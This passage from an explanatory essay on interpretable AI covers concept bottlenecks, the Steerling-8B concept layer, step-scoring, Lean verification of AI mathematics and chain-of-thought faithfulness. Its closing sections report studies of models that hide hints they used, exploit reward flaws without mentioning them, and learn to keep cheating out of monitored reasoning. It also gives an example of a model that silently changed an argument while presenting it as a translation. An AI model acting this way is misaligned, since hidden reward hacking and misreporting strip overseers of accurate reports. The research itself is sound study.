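Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining the prediction with describing the bird. The list may omit much of what distinguishes a raven from a crow, but without leakage it contains everything the predictor received. The paper's stronger point is the practical one that a partial explanation from an accurate model may be more useful to a user than a full explanation of a model that is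 wrong about half the time.

### When a true correction does harm

Espinosa Zarlenga had conceded that the two conditions alone don't guarantee useful corrections, since the result also depends on how the predictor combines its inputs. Later in 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that correcting a concept the model sometimes gets wrong can raise the average error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as anyone likes.

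The proof constructs a small example, which is easier to follow in medical terms. Suppose that severity equals 1 point for a bone spur plus 10 points for a fracture. "Bone spur" is a named concept, and "fracture" is missing from the list. An unnamed unit outputs 0 if the *predicted* spur and the fracture agree (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The predictor works out whether there is a fracture from the spur score and this unit together. For a patient with a spur and no fracture, the true severity is 1, and the following happens:

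1. The encoder misses the spur and outputs 0. There is no fracture either, so the unnamed unit also outputs 0.
2. The predictor combines "no spur" with "agree", infers that there is no fracture and gives a severity of 0. It is off by 1.
3. A radiologist corrects the spur to 1, but the unnamed unit still outputs 0. The predictor combines "spur" with "agree", infers a fracture and gives a severity of 11. It is now off by 10.

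If the encoder makes this kind of mistake for 1 per cent of patients, correcting all the mistakes raises the mean squared error from 0.01 to 1. Making the fracture worth more points raises the error further.

The example shows that the two conditions guarantee nothing about corrections. It is not evidence against Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, which would penalise the jump to 11 because correcting the example's only concept means correcting every concept. The term is weaker with longer lists, because it covers only the case in which every concept is correct. A radiologist with 50 concepts on the screen might correct two or three. The predictor then receives a mixture of corrected scores, uncorrected scores and an unchanged residual channel, which training may never have included.

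Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term for partial corrections. During training, a program corrects a random set of concepts, corrects one more and applies

step penalty = max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)

If the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.42, the penalty is 0.12, and if the loss falls, the penalty is zero. The researchers prevent the penalty from changing the concept scores directly, so it acts only on the residual channel and the predictor.

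The test used 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes, with 32 unnamed units in each model. A program corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without either term, correcting all 50 concepts made predictions worse on average. With the first term, full correction helped slightly, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. Adding the second term, the step penalty, cut that share to 51.4 per cent. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78 per cent in all three versions.

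Those shares count any rise in the loss, and most of the rises were small. At the worst point in the sampled orders, the model's average loss was 0.0054 higher than without corrections when it had only the first term, and 0.0004 higher when it had both. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability assigned to the right species by about half a per cent of its value. These are averages over all the test photographs, so the predictions for some birds could have become much worse.

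Corrections also did more harm when the concept list left more of the task unexplained. They are therefore riskiest in the models where a residual channel is most justified. The experiment can't show how often a radiologist would run into the problem, because people choose which concepts to correct and sometimes correct them wrongly.

### What can an auditor infer from the list?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a patient's sex affects the grade a hospital's model gives a knee X-ray. Sex isn't among the ten displayed concepts.

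If Almudévar and colleagues are right, the absence of the patient's sex from the concept list doesn't prove that an ordinary bottleneck's scores carry no information about it. The auditor can use their test, training a small network to predict sex from the true concepts, with and without the model's scores. If the scores improve the prediction, they carry information about sex, though the auditor still has to find out whether the predictor uses it. If they don't, that is reassuring, but a more powerful network might still find such information.

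The auditor can conclude more if the predictor receives only yes-or-no answers and has no residual channel. Sex can then affect the grade only by changing one of those answers, and a radiologist can check each answer against the X-ray. Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts are a reason to keep the list of concepts short, because many answers together can reveal a property that none of them names.

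In the kind of model Espinosa Zarlenga defends, the list of named concepts is incomplete by design. The auditor can read how much each named concept added to the grade if the final step is linear, but can't rule out an effect of sex. To check how much the unnamed units matter, the auditor can replace them with their average values and count how many grades change. If 2 per cent change, the list accounts for nearly all the decisions, but if 40 per cent change, the hospital shouldn't present the list as the reason for a grade.

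The results of Verghese and colleagues bear on a different claim, that radiologists can fix the model's errors by correcting its concepts. A demonstration in which someone corrects all ten concepts doesn't establish this. The auditor should ask for error rates after one, two and three corrections to the concepts that radiologists at that hospital change most often.

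## Can a large language model be built to account for its own outputs?

The bottlenecks described so far choose among a few grades, species or diseases. A language model repeatedly chooses among about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its text can be about anything, so a list like the 112 bird attributes would be far too short.

In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters and a list of more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity, and the measurements of Steerling-8B reported here are the company's own.

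### Labelling eleven billion passages

Nobody could add concept labels to a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues used other models to do it:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. Mistral-Small, an open language model, tagged each passage with phrases for its topic, purpose and tone. One passage about a Pokémon game got tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "technical". This produced about 14 million different tags.
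2. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" fell together. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each cluster was, and the researchers discarded about 17,000.
3. Mistral-Small gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had over 33,000 concepts.
4. They trained a smaller network to predict the concepts from text and ran it on all 11 billion passages of the training data.

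A language model then rated the labels' relevance from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels from the last step averaged only 2.94 on new passages. The researchers counted scores of 2 or more as a success, which requires only that the concept be "at least minimally present". Steerling-8B therefore learned its concepts from labels that were usually relevant, but often only marginally so.

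### How a token's score splits

For each position in a text, an ordinary language model computes a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The output layer has a row of weights W for every token. A token's score is the sum of the numbers in h, weighted by that token's row, and the token with the highest score gets the highest probability.

In Steerling-8B, a concept layer sits between the network and the output layer and splits the hidden state into three parts:

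h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept contributes its activation, a number from 0 to 1, multiplied by its direction, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The unknown concepts, about 101,000 in total or three for every known one, work the same way, but nobody supplied labels for them. After the later stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token.

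Suppose a tiny model is continuing the sentence "The borrower has missed two" and its hidden state is (2.0, 1.5). The output weights are (2, 1) for "payments" and (−1, 2) for "flights".

| Part | Activation × direction | Part of h | Adds to "payments" | Adds to "flights" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: loan repayment | 0.9 × (2, 1) | (1.8, 0.9) | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Known: air travel | 0.1 × (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.0 | 0.5 |
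| Unknown concept 512 | 0.5 × (0.4, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Remainder | | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | | (2.0, 1.5) | 5.5 | 1.0 |

The difference of 4.5 makes "payments" about 90 times as likely as "flights". If a user sets "loan repayment" to zero and leaves the other parts alone, both scores become 1.0 and the two words are equally likely.

The columns add up exactly because the output layer only multiplies and adds, and the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. Shuffling all the concept names would not change the totals. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* says the direct path from the network to the output layer is removed, but the remainder in effect restores it. Unless a user edits something, the three parts sum to h, so the output layer receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer.

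Whether the split is informative therefore depends on training, which combines four penalties. The first is for wrong predictions of the text. The second is for concept activations that don't match the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the model combines the activations k of the passage's tokens:

probability that the concept is present = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

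With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the result is about 0.93. A single high activation is enough to make the result high, and during most of training the model receives no information about which word expresses the concept.

The third penalty trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and the fourth discourages overlap between the two groups. The researchers also blanked out some of the remainder at random during training to keep the model from relying on it too heavily. To limit leakage, they often replaced the predicted activations with the correct labels, but phased this out before training ended.

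### Three ways to trace an output

Steerling-8B can trace a passage it has written to words in the prompt, to concepts and to training data.

The trace to the prompt relies on how the model was trained. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so training hides random tokens behind a mask and the model fills them in. This makes the mask a familiar signal for "no information here". To rate a word in the prompt, a program starts with the mask's numerical code, changes it in small steps to the word's numerical code, and adds up the estimated effect on the output score. Training includes the two ends of this path but not the blends of word and mask between them, although Madsen and colleagues write that the model was trained on the states along the path. A user can check a rating more directly by masking the word and running the model again.

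To make the concept trace, the program adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a passage and ranks the concepts by total. This is the only one of the three traces that comes directly from the arithmetic that produces the output.

The training-data trace is a similarity search. A small network translates the model's internal numbers for a passage into the same kind of numerical code that the labelling network produced for the 11 billion training passages, and the program retrieves the passages with the closest codes. In a test with 1,000 passages taken from the index itself, the right passage was among the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the index works, but not that the retrieved text influenced the output, and the researchers explicitly don't claim that it did. To test influence, they would have to retrain the model without that text and see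 whether the output changed.

Guide Labs' promotional piece *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) goes further and claims to trace outputs "directly to their training sources". In one example, the model writes a story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville, and the retrieved passages describe a mystery at a school and a visit to a farm. These passages resemble the story in style, but nothing in the example suggests that the model would have written a different story without them.

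### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues worried that Mistral-Small might give fluent names to meaningless clusters, so they had nine people assess 100 concepts, typically with three people per concept. Participants saw only a list of words that were unusually common in passages labelled with the concept. They proposed a name and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55 per cent of responses, rated the words as borderline in 27 per cent and as incoherent in 17 per cent.

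In a second round, eight people compared names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The model is evidently good at naming a list of words, even compared with people. But 34 concepts are only about 0.1 per cent of the library, and the participants judged word lists rather than whole passages. The researchers accept that the study doesn't validate every concept.

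The study also tested the labels for the training text, not the concepts inside the finished model. To test those concepts, the researchers listed the tokens that each concept's direction favoured most and asked Mistral-Small to rate how well they matched the concept's name. A score of 4 out of 5 meant that most of the tokens fitted, and 3 meant that many were off topic. The average was 3.77 before instruction training, in which a model learns to answer requests. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model detects known concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. If the labels come from the company's own labelling network, this high score may partly reflect the model reproducing that network's mistakes.

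### How much goes through the named concepts?

To measure how much of a prediction the concepts account for, Madsen and colleagues ignore minus signs and calculate

concept share = (known + unknown) / (known + unknown + remainder)

The share for "payments" in the example above is (4.5 + 0.7) / 5.5, or about 95 per cent. The share averages 87.6 per cent for Steerling-8B, and 89.3 per cent after instruction training.

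These figures count named and unnamed concepts together. In the example, the named concepts contribute 4.5 and the unnamed ones 0.7, so the named concepts alone account for 82 per cent. If the two contributions were swapped, the named share would fall to 13 per cent, but the concept share would still be 95 per cent. Training also pushes the unnamed concepts to fill in whatever the named ones miss, so a model could have a high concept share even if its named concepts contributed almost nothing. An auditor needs the named share, and could calculate it because Guide Labs has published the model's weights.

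The evidence on whether the model needs the remainder is mixed. According to the release announcement, deleting it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when the researchers trained smaller models without a remainder, performance fell so much that they decided to keep it. The remainder may matter more during training than afterwards, or for abilities that those benchmarks don't test.

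### Does the model use the concepts, or only display them?

In a post headed *Steerling-8B* on the forum LessWrong, the user simulus objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The user called this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool used to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to pass the inspection while making its decisions through computations the tool doesn't detect. The user asked for corrections and for the views of interpretability researchers.

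A known concept's contribution is part of the sum that decides the token, and changing it changes the score by a predictable amount. The objection is therefore wrong if taken literally, but a weaker version of it holds. The network could set "loan repayment" to 0.9 because it was trained to, give that concept a direction with little effect on the choice of words, and choose the words through the unknown concepts. The display would then show the concept's small contribution accurately but would not explain why the network chose those words.

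In steering experiments on 72 randomly chosen concepts, the researchers added a concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers below the concept layer while the model wrote 128 tokens. A language model then rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well written the text was, each from 0 to 2.

| Version of the model | Method | Concept present | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
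| After pretraining | no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| After pretraining | asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| After pretraining | adding the direction | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After further training | adding the direction | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Adding a direction clearly brought the concept into the text, more strongly than asking for it did. This is good evidence that the directions affect what the model writes. But the text was worse than with a prompt, and for about a third of the concepts the matching unit in the concept layer stayed close to zero however strongly the researchers added the direction. They think both problems arose because pretraining never included such additions.

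They then trained the model to respond to steering. In four short phases, they added a concept's direction and penalised the model if the concept's unit stayed off or if the output didn't favour words typical of the concept. Good steering scores after this are weaker evidence about how the model normally writes, because the researchers had trained it to pass a very similar test. However, the phases don't explain most of the increase in the concept score. In a smaller trial, further training without them raised it from 1.07 to 1.21, and adding them brought it to 1.24. They mainly improved quality, which rose from 0.99 to 1.14.

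Guide Labs also used its concepts to block harmful answers. On prompts about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects, the share of harmful outputs fell from 80 to 29 per cent. The method suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers and copied the concept pattern of the sentence "I cannot help with that." The second step can produce a refusal whether or not the suppressed concepts had caused the harmful answer. The figure also doesn't measure how the model handles harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score zero. The company says it has "only begun to stress-test" the method's reliability.

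A better test of the objection would let the model write normally until the last step. An outside group could delete the top-ranked named concepts from the final sum, or instead delete the same number of randomly chosen active ones, and compare how often the next token changes in each case. No one outside Guide Labs seems to have published a test of Steerling-8B.

### What does the concept layer cost?

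Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computation. Across seven benchmarks, it averaged 51.6 per cent, while the six comparison models averaged 57.8 per cent. It beat LLaMA2 7B, which averaged 48.2 per cent, but was far behind OLMo 2 7B, which averaged 67.3 per cent.

The gap was larger after instruction training. Steerling-8B scored 33.6 per cent on six benchmarks, while five comparison models averaged 45.4 per cent. The comparison models all date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results show that a model of this kind can compete with older small systems, but not whether it can compete with the best current ones.

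These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training. To measure that effect, the researchers trained pairs of smaller models on the same data, one with the layer and one without. They did this for both the diffusion design and the more common design that predicts one token after another. In both cases, the layer only slightly changed the rate at which prediction error falls with more computation, and the researchers found no penalty that grew with scale.

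This is encouraging, though the evidence covers a limited range. The paper describes the experiments as spanning three orders of magnitude of computation, but the budgets it lists for the small models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets. The researchers also acknowledge that the smallest models probably exaggerate the benefit of scale. The concept layer holds these models back most because it accounts for 89 per cent of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter network, compared with only 4 per cent in Steerling-8B.

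They also report that the concepts improved with scale. Larger training budgets brought more accurate concept detection, a larger concept share, less overlap between known and unknown concepts, and a better match between names and tokens. Steerling-8B roughly continued these trends, although its concept share was 87.6 per cent, below the 91.5 per cent extrapolated from the small models. Instruction training then nearly doubled the measure of overlap, from 1.55 to 2.86. Greater overlap makes it harder to tell from the contributions of the named concepts how much a subject affected the output, because the unknown concepts may also carry information about that subject.

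### Other ways to build a readable language model

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that build transparency into the model. Under its definition, a design is intrinsically interpretable if the model uses its readable parts to compute the output, so that changing them changes the result. Steerling-8B meets this definition, but so do designs that make quite different parts readable.

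CB-LLM also combines named concepts with an unlabelled path, but its concept sets are much narrower. Those for sorting news articles cover categories such as sport, business and technology. CB-LLM uses adversarial training to keep information about the named concepts out of the unlabelled path. A second network is trained to recover that information, and the model is trained to prevent it from doing so. Steerling-8B only penalises overlap that a linear formula can detect. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the relevant kind of overlap because their model's output layer is also linear.

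A Backpack language model makes the meanings of words readable. It stores several fixed lists of numbers for each word, which tend to capture different senses. For "bank", one list might make words about money more likely, and another might do the same for words about rivers. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the lists for all the words so far, where no weight is negative. A reader can see which senses contributed, but it remains hard to follow how the weights depend on the whole context.

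Codebook features need no labels. The model replaces its hidden states with combinations of a few entries from a learned dictionary. People can look at the texts that activate an entry and try to name it. This avoids the errors of an automatic labeller, but the names come after training and somebody has to check them. Gao and colleagues note that researchers have tested the method only on relatively small models and a few tasks.

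Sparse networks come closest to making the calculation itself readable. During training, a penalty pushes most weights or activations to zero. If only five of a unit's 1,000 incoming weights are nonzero, a person can trace those five connections back and perhaps work out what the unit does. But strong sparsity makes training harder and can reduce what the model can learn.

### Below the concept layer

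Steerling-8B doesn't offer that kind of access. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". About 96 per cent of the parameters lie outside the concept layer. Nearly all of these are in an ordinary deep network that computes the hidden state from which the layer derives its concepts. A user can see that the concept "loan repayment" had an activation of 0.9 and which words in the prompt affected the output, but not how the network computed that value from the prompt.

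The concepts are also mostly topics. Suppose a bank gives the model an applicant's payslips and bank statements and asks whether to lend, and the model writes "decline". The concept trace might list "loan default", "household debt" and a formal tone, but it could list the same concepts for "approve". If the model had misread the monthly pay as 2,150 instead of 2,510, the loan officer couldn't find the error from this list. She would need the figures the model worked with, which it could write out as a chain of thought before answering.

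## When a model shows its working, what can be checked?

A loan officer who wants the figures behind a model's "decline" can have the model write out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The text might read: "Take-home pay is 2,150. Debt payments are 980. That is 45.6 per cent, above the limit of 40, so decline." She can check the pay figure against the payslip, which she couldn't do with a list of topics. But she also needs to know whether the steps are correct and whether they produced the answer.

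The pay figure is the same misreading of 2,510 as before. If she corrects it and lets the model continue, the model approves the loan, so the steps did drive the decision despite the error.

For another applicant, the model writes that debt payments of 900 are 30 per cent of a take-home pay of 3,000, and approves the loan. Every step is correct. The officer then changes the employer's name on the letter from a famous company to an unknown one and runs the model again. It declines, citing a short employment contract that was also in the file the first time. The employer's name changed the decision, but neither explanation mentions it.

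### Scoring each step

Developers can train a second model to score each step, which helps to find errors. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on individual steps, using primary-school maths problems. Training on answers alone gave about as many right answers and required less labelling, but the reasoning was less sound. With feedback on the steps, or from a model that imitated such feedback, 3.4 per cent of right answers rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best earlier system.

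Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) extended the method to competition problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps as right, wrong or neutral, and a model learned to estimate the probability that each new step was correct. The score for a solution is the product of these probabilities:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three steps have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 of being correct, these multiply to give about 0.56 for the whole solution, and the person checking the work knows to look at the third step. When the scorer that rates each step chose among many attempted solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a scorer trained only on final answers.

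Checking the steps matters more as problems get harder. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that, among solutions with the right final answer, about 5 per cent contained a wrong step on primary-school problems and about 43 per cent did on olympiad problems. Their largest scorer reached an F1 score of 78.3 out of 100 on a test that requires finding the first wrong step, or recognising that there is none. A scorer this accurate can help people choose which steps to check, but it is far from guaranteeing that the steps are right.

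Even a much better scorer would have trouble with long solutions. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of sound steps, and its mistakes were independent, a sound 50-step solution would have only a 36 per cent chance of passing with no steps flagged.

The scorer is also a deep network, so its output needs checking too. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system in which one model grades a proof and lists its faults, and a second model judges whether those faults are real. Training with this judge raised the average quality of the grader's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the judge itself. That figure would not reflect faults that both models overlook.

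A 2026 project at Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into a formal language, and relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations meant the same as the originals. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a reader who examined one of the books. The project had claimed to cover 56 per cent of that book's target statements, but the reader could not find a single accurate translation of them.

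### Running a program instead

The model can also write its working as a program for ordinary software to run. For the loan, it might be this:

```
pay = 2510
debt = 980
ratio = debt / pay
decision = "decline" if ratio > 0.40 else "approve"
```

The software calculates 0.390 and prints "approve". Here the working does determine the answer, because the bank takes the answer only from the program's output. The arithmetic is also reliable. In *PAL* (2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues had a language model write short Python programs for primary-school problems, and it solved 72.0 per cent of them, against 65.6 per cent when it reasoned in prose. When they made the numbers much larger, the prose method fell below 25 per cent, while the programs still solved about 61 per cent.

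Running a program may not reveal faults in the program itself. The software would calculate just as accurately if the program misstated the pay as 2,150, and a program consisting only of the line `decision = "approve"` would run without an error. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built a system in which a model writes a program and a solver executes it, and they claim faithfulness only for the part that the solver executes. How the model turns a question into a program remains opaque, as the selector did in rationale models.

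Tests can miss many errors in AI-written code. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites a standard set of programming problems on which many AI-written solutions had been counted as correct. When other researchers made the tests more thorough, a substantial share of those solutions failed.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly. People and AI systems can write theorems and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so a model can try thousands of proofs and the checker will reject the bad ones.

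A Lean file may still contain the word `sorry`, which marks a gap the author promises to fill, or add its own axioms. Lean has a command that lists the axioms any theorem depends on, so both are easy to detect.

The checker certifies the formal statement, which somebody had to translate from words. Bastounis and colleagues give a deliberately simple example. If a model is asked to formalise "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and writes "prime" for "odd", it can still produce a valid proof, since there are infinitely many primes too. The checker cannot detect the error because it has no access to the sentence the mathematician had in mind.

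Other mismatches are harder to spot. Lean has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Bastounis and colleagues use it to define n as the smallest number for which the equation x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. Lean therefore sets n to 0 and accepts a theorem about 1/(n + 1), although the written text leaves that quantity undefined.

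The proof can differ from the written one as well as the statement. In another of their examples, a user gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, this argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0

The theorem is true but the argument is wrong. At x = 0 the left side is 1 but the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The user asked the model to translate this argument into Lean, but the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the supposed translation had passed would think the original argument was sound.

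Bastounis and colleagues explain why a model translating an argument into Lean is likely to change it. When the only test is whether Lean accepts the result, the model revises its translation until it passes. If the original argument contains an error, the model has to change the argument to pass.

They found a real mismatch between a paper and its Lean version in OpenAI's best-known result. On 8 September 2026, the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published it as a paper with a Lean version. One estimate in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean estimate needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. A second estimate has a different bound and is proved by a different method in the Lean version.

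That does not make the theorem false, and Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replies that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, a computer has checked only the proof in code, and the one that mathematicians can comfortably read still needs ordinary peer review.

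Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because deciding whether a definition refers to anything can be harder than any problem a computer can solve. The result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician can still read one particular statement and confirm that it says what it should, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. In Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines, the theorem itself takes one line. The reader also has to check the definitions that line relies on, as the empty set shows.

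### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. According to the repository, about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues".

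Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that over the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. It withdrew the three because a sign error ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the collection, but this isn't an error rate because it counts only the problems OpenAI found quickly.

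Specialists have been slow to review the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory. He found seven notable, and only one with a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which make up more than half.

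OpenAI had set a higher standard earlier in the year, when the model formalised every argument for the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first this time too. That seems right, since a reader with limited time could then have started by comparing statements instead of looking for sign errors.

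### Matching the check to the claim

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for handling this many results. They separate the *claim* in the author's words, the *artefact* that a tool runs, such as a Lean theorem or a statistical script, and the resulting *verdict*. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't make the step from claim to artefact any more reliable.

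The procedure fixes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one. An AI system then writes a formal version of each claim for each tool, without copying from another tool's code, and translates each version literally back into a sentence. An auditor, who may be another AI system, compares these sentences with the original claims and changes one condition at a time. If a proof still passes without a condition that the theorem is supposed to need, the formal version probably doesn't use that condition. A person states the claims at the start, settles ambiguous readings, rules on every mismatch and accepts or rejects the final verdicts.

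They tried the first part of this on two statements. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n, and the other was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, about 0.3679, so the second statement is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. The system ran both readings.

| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | proved | proved, with one step outside the tool | proved |
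| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | refuted | inconclusive | refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | proved | inconclusive | proved |

Only the author can say which reading they meant. Agreement between tools is limited evidence. If the system had checked only the rounded reading, two tools would have confirmed it and none would have reported an error, even if the author had meant the exact value.

The run was very small, and Eigner and colleagues don't present it as an evaluation. They didn't carry out the audit and haven't measured how many mismatches the procedure catches or how much time it saves. The same AI system wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have misread a claim the same way in all three.

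For a theorem, correctness is nearly all that matters. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. A loan decision, however, can be unfair even when the applicant's debt ratio is calculated correctly, for example if the bank approved her because of her employer's name.

### Did the steps produce the answer?

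To find out, researchers change something and watch what happens to the answer or the text. In the hint test, they first ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint very likely influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it:

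acknowledgement rate = switches where the text mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If 40 of 100 answers switch and ten of the texts mention the hint, the rate is 25 per cent.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the right answer to each was A. The models became more likely to choose A, but only one of the 426 explanations that supported the biased answer mentioned the pattern.

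The models in that test wrote brief explanations when prompted. Newer reasoning models are trained with rewards for working through problems at length. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether their texts are more complete. Across six kinds of hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. For the more troubling hints, such as answers that the model had apparently obtained without permission, the averages were 20 and 29 per cent. The rates were also lower on harder questions. Claude's texts were longer on average when they left out the hint than when they acknowledged it, so it was not omitting the hint to save space.

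The same group also trained models on tasks where a planted flaw let them earn full reward for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time. In five of the six tasks, they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of their texts.

These results rule out treating a chain of thought as a full list of causes, but the written steps may still affect the answer. Researchers test this by altering the steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the text short at different points and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let it continue. Cutting the text changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three of eight sets of questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

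If the answer stays the same after steps are removed or altered, there is more than one possible explanation. The model may have computed the answer before writing anything, or it may have used the steps and been able to redo the missing ones without writing them down. If a mistake was inserted, the model may have detected and corrected it. A changed answer is easier to interpret. If changing "2,150" to "2,510" turns "decline" into "approve", the answer depended on that figure, though it may have depended on other things too.

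### How training can empty the text

Since a chain of thought sometimes reveals misconduct, it is tempting to penalise a model whenever it writes about cheating. Suppose that a model gets 10 points for a solution that passes the tests and loses 6 if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning:

reward = test score − 6 × (monitor flags the text)

An honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30 per cent of the time and earns 3 points on average. Cheating earns 10 points, but a penalty reduces this to 4 if the model writes about it. Training moves the model towards whatever earns the most points, so the penalty teaches it to leave the evidence out of its writing while it continues to cheat.

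*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at OpenAI in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of a type of cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model at first cheated less. With more training it cheated often again, and its reasoning no longer revealed the cheating.

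Rewarding a model for how its reasoning reads, such as for sounding polite or confident, favours text that pleases the grader over text that records the work, even if nobody intends this. The same problem arose with concept bottlenecks, whose scores can match their labels well while also carrying other information.

### Measuring monitorability

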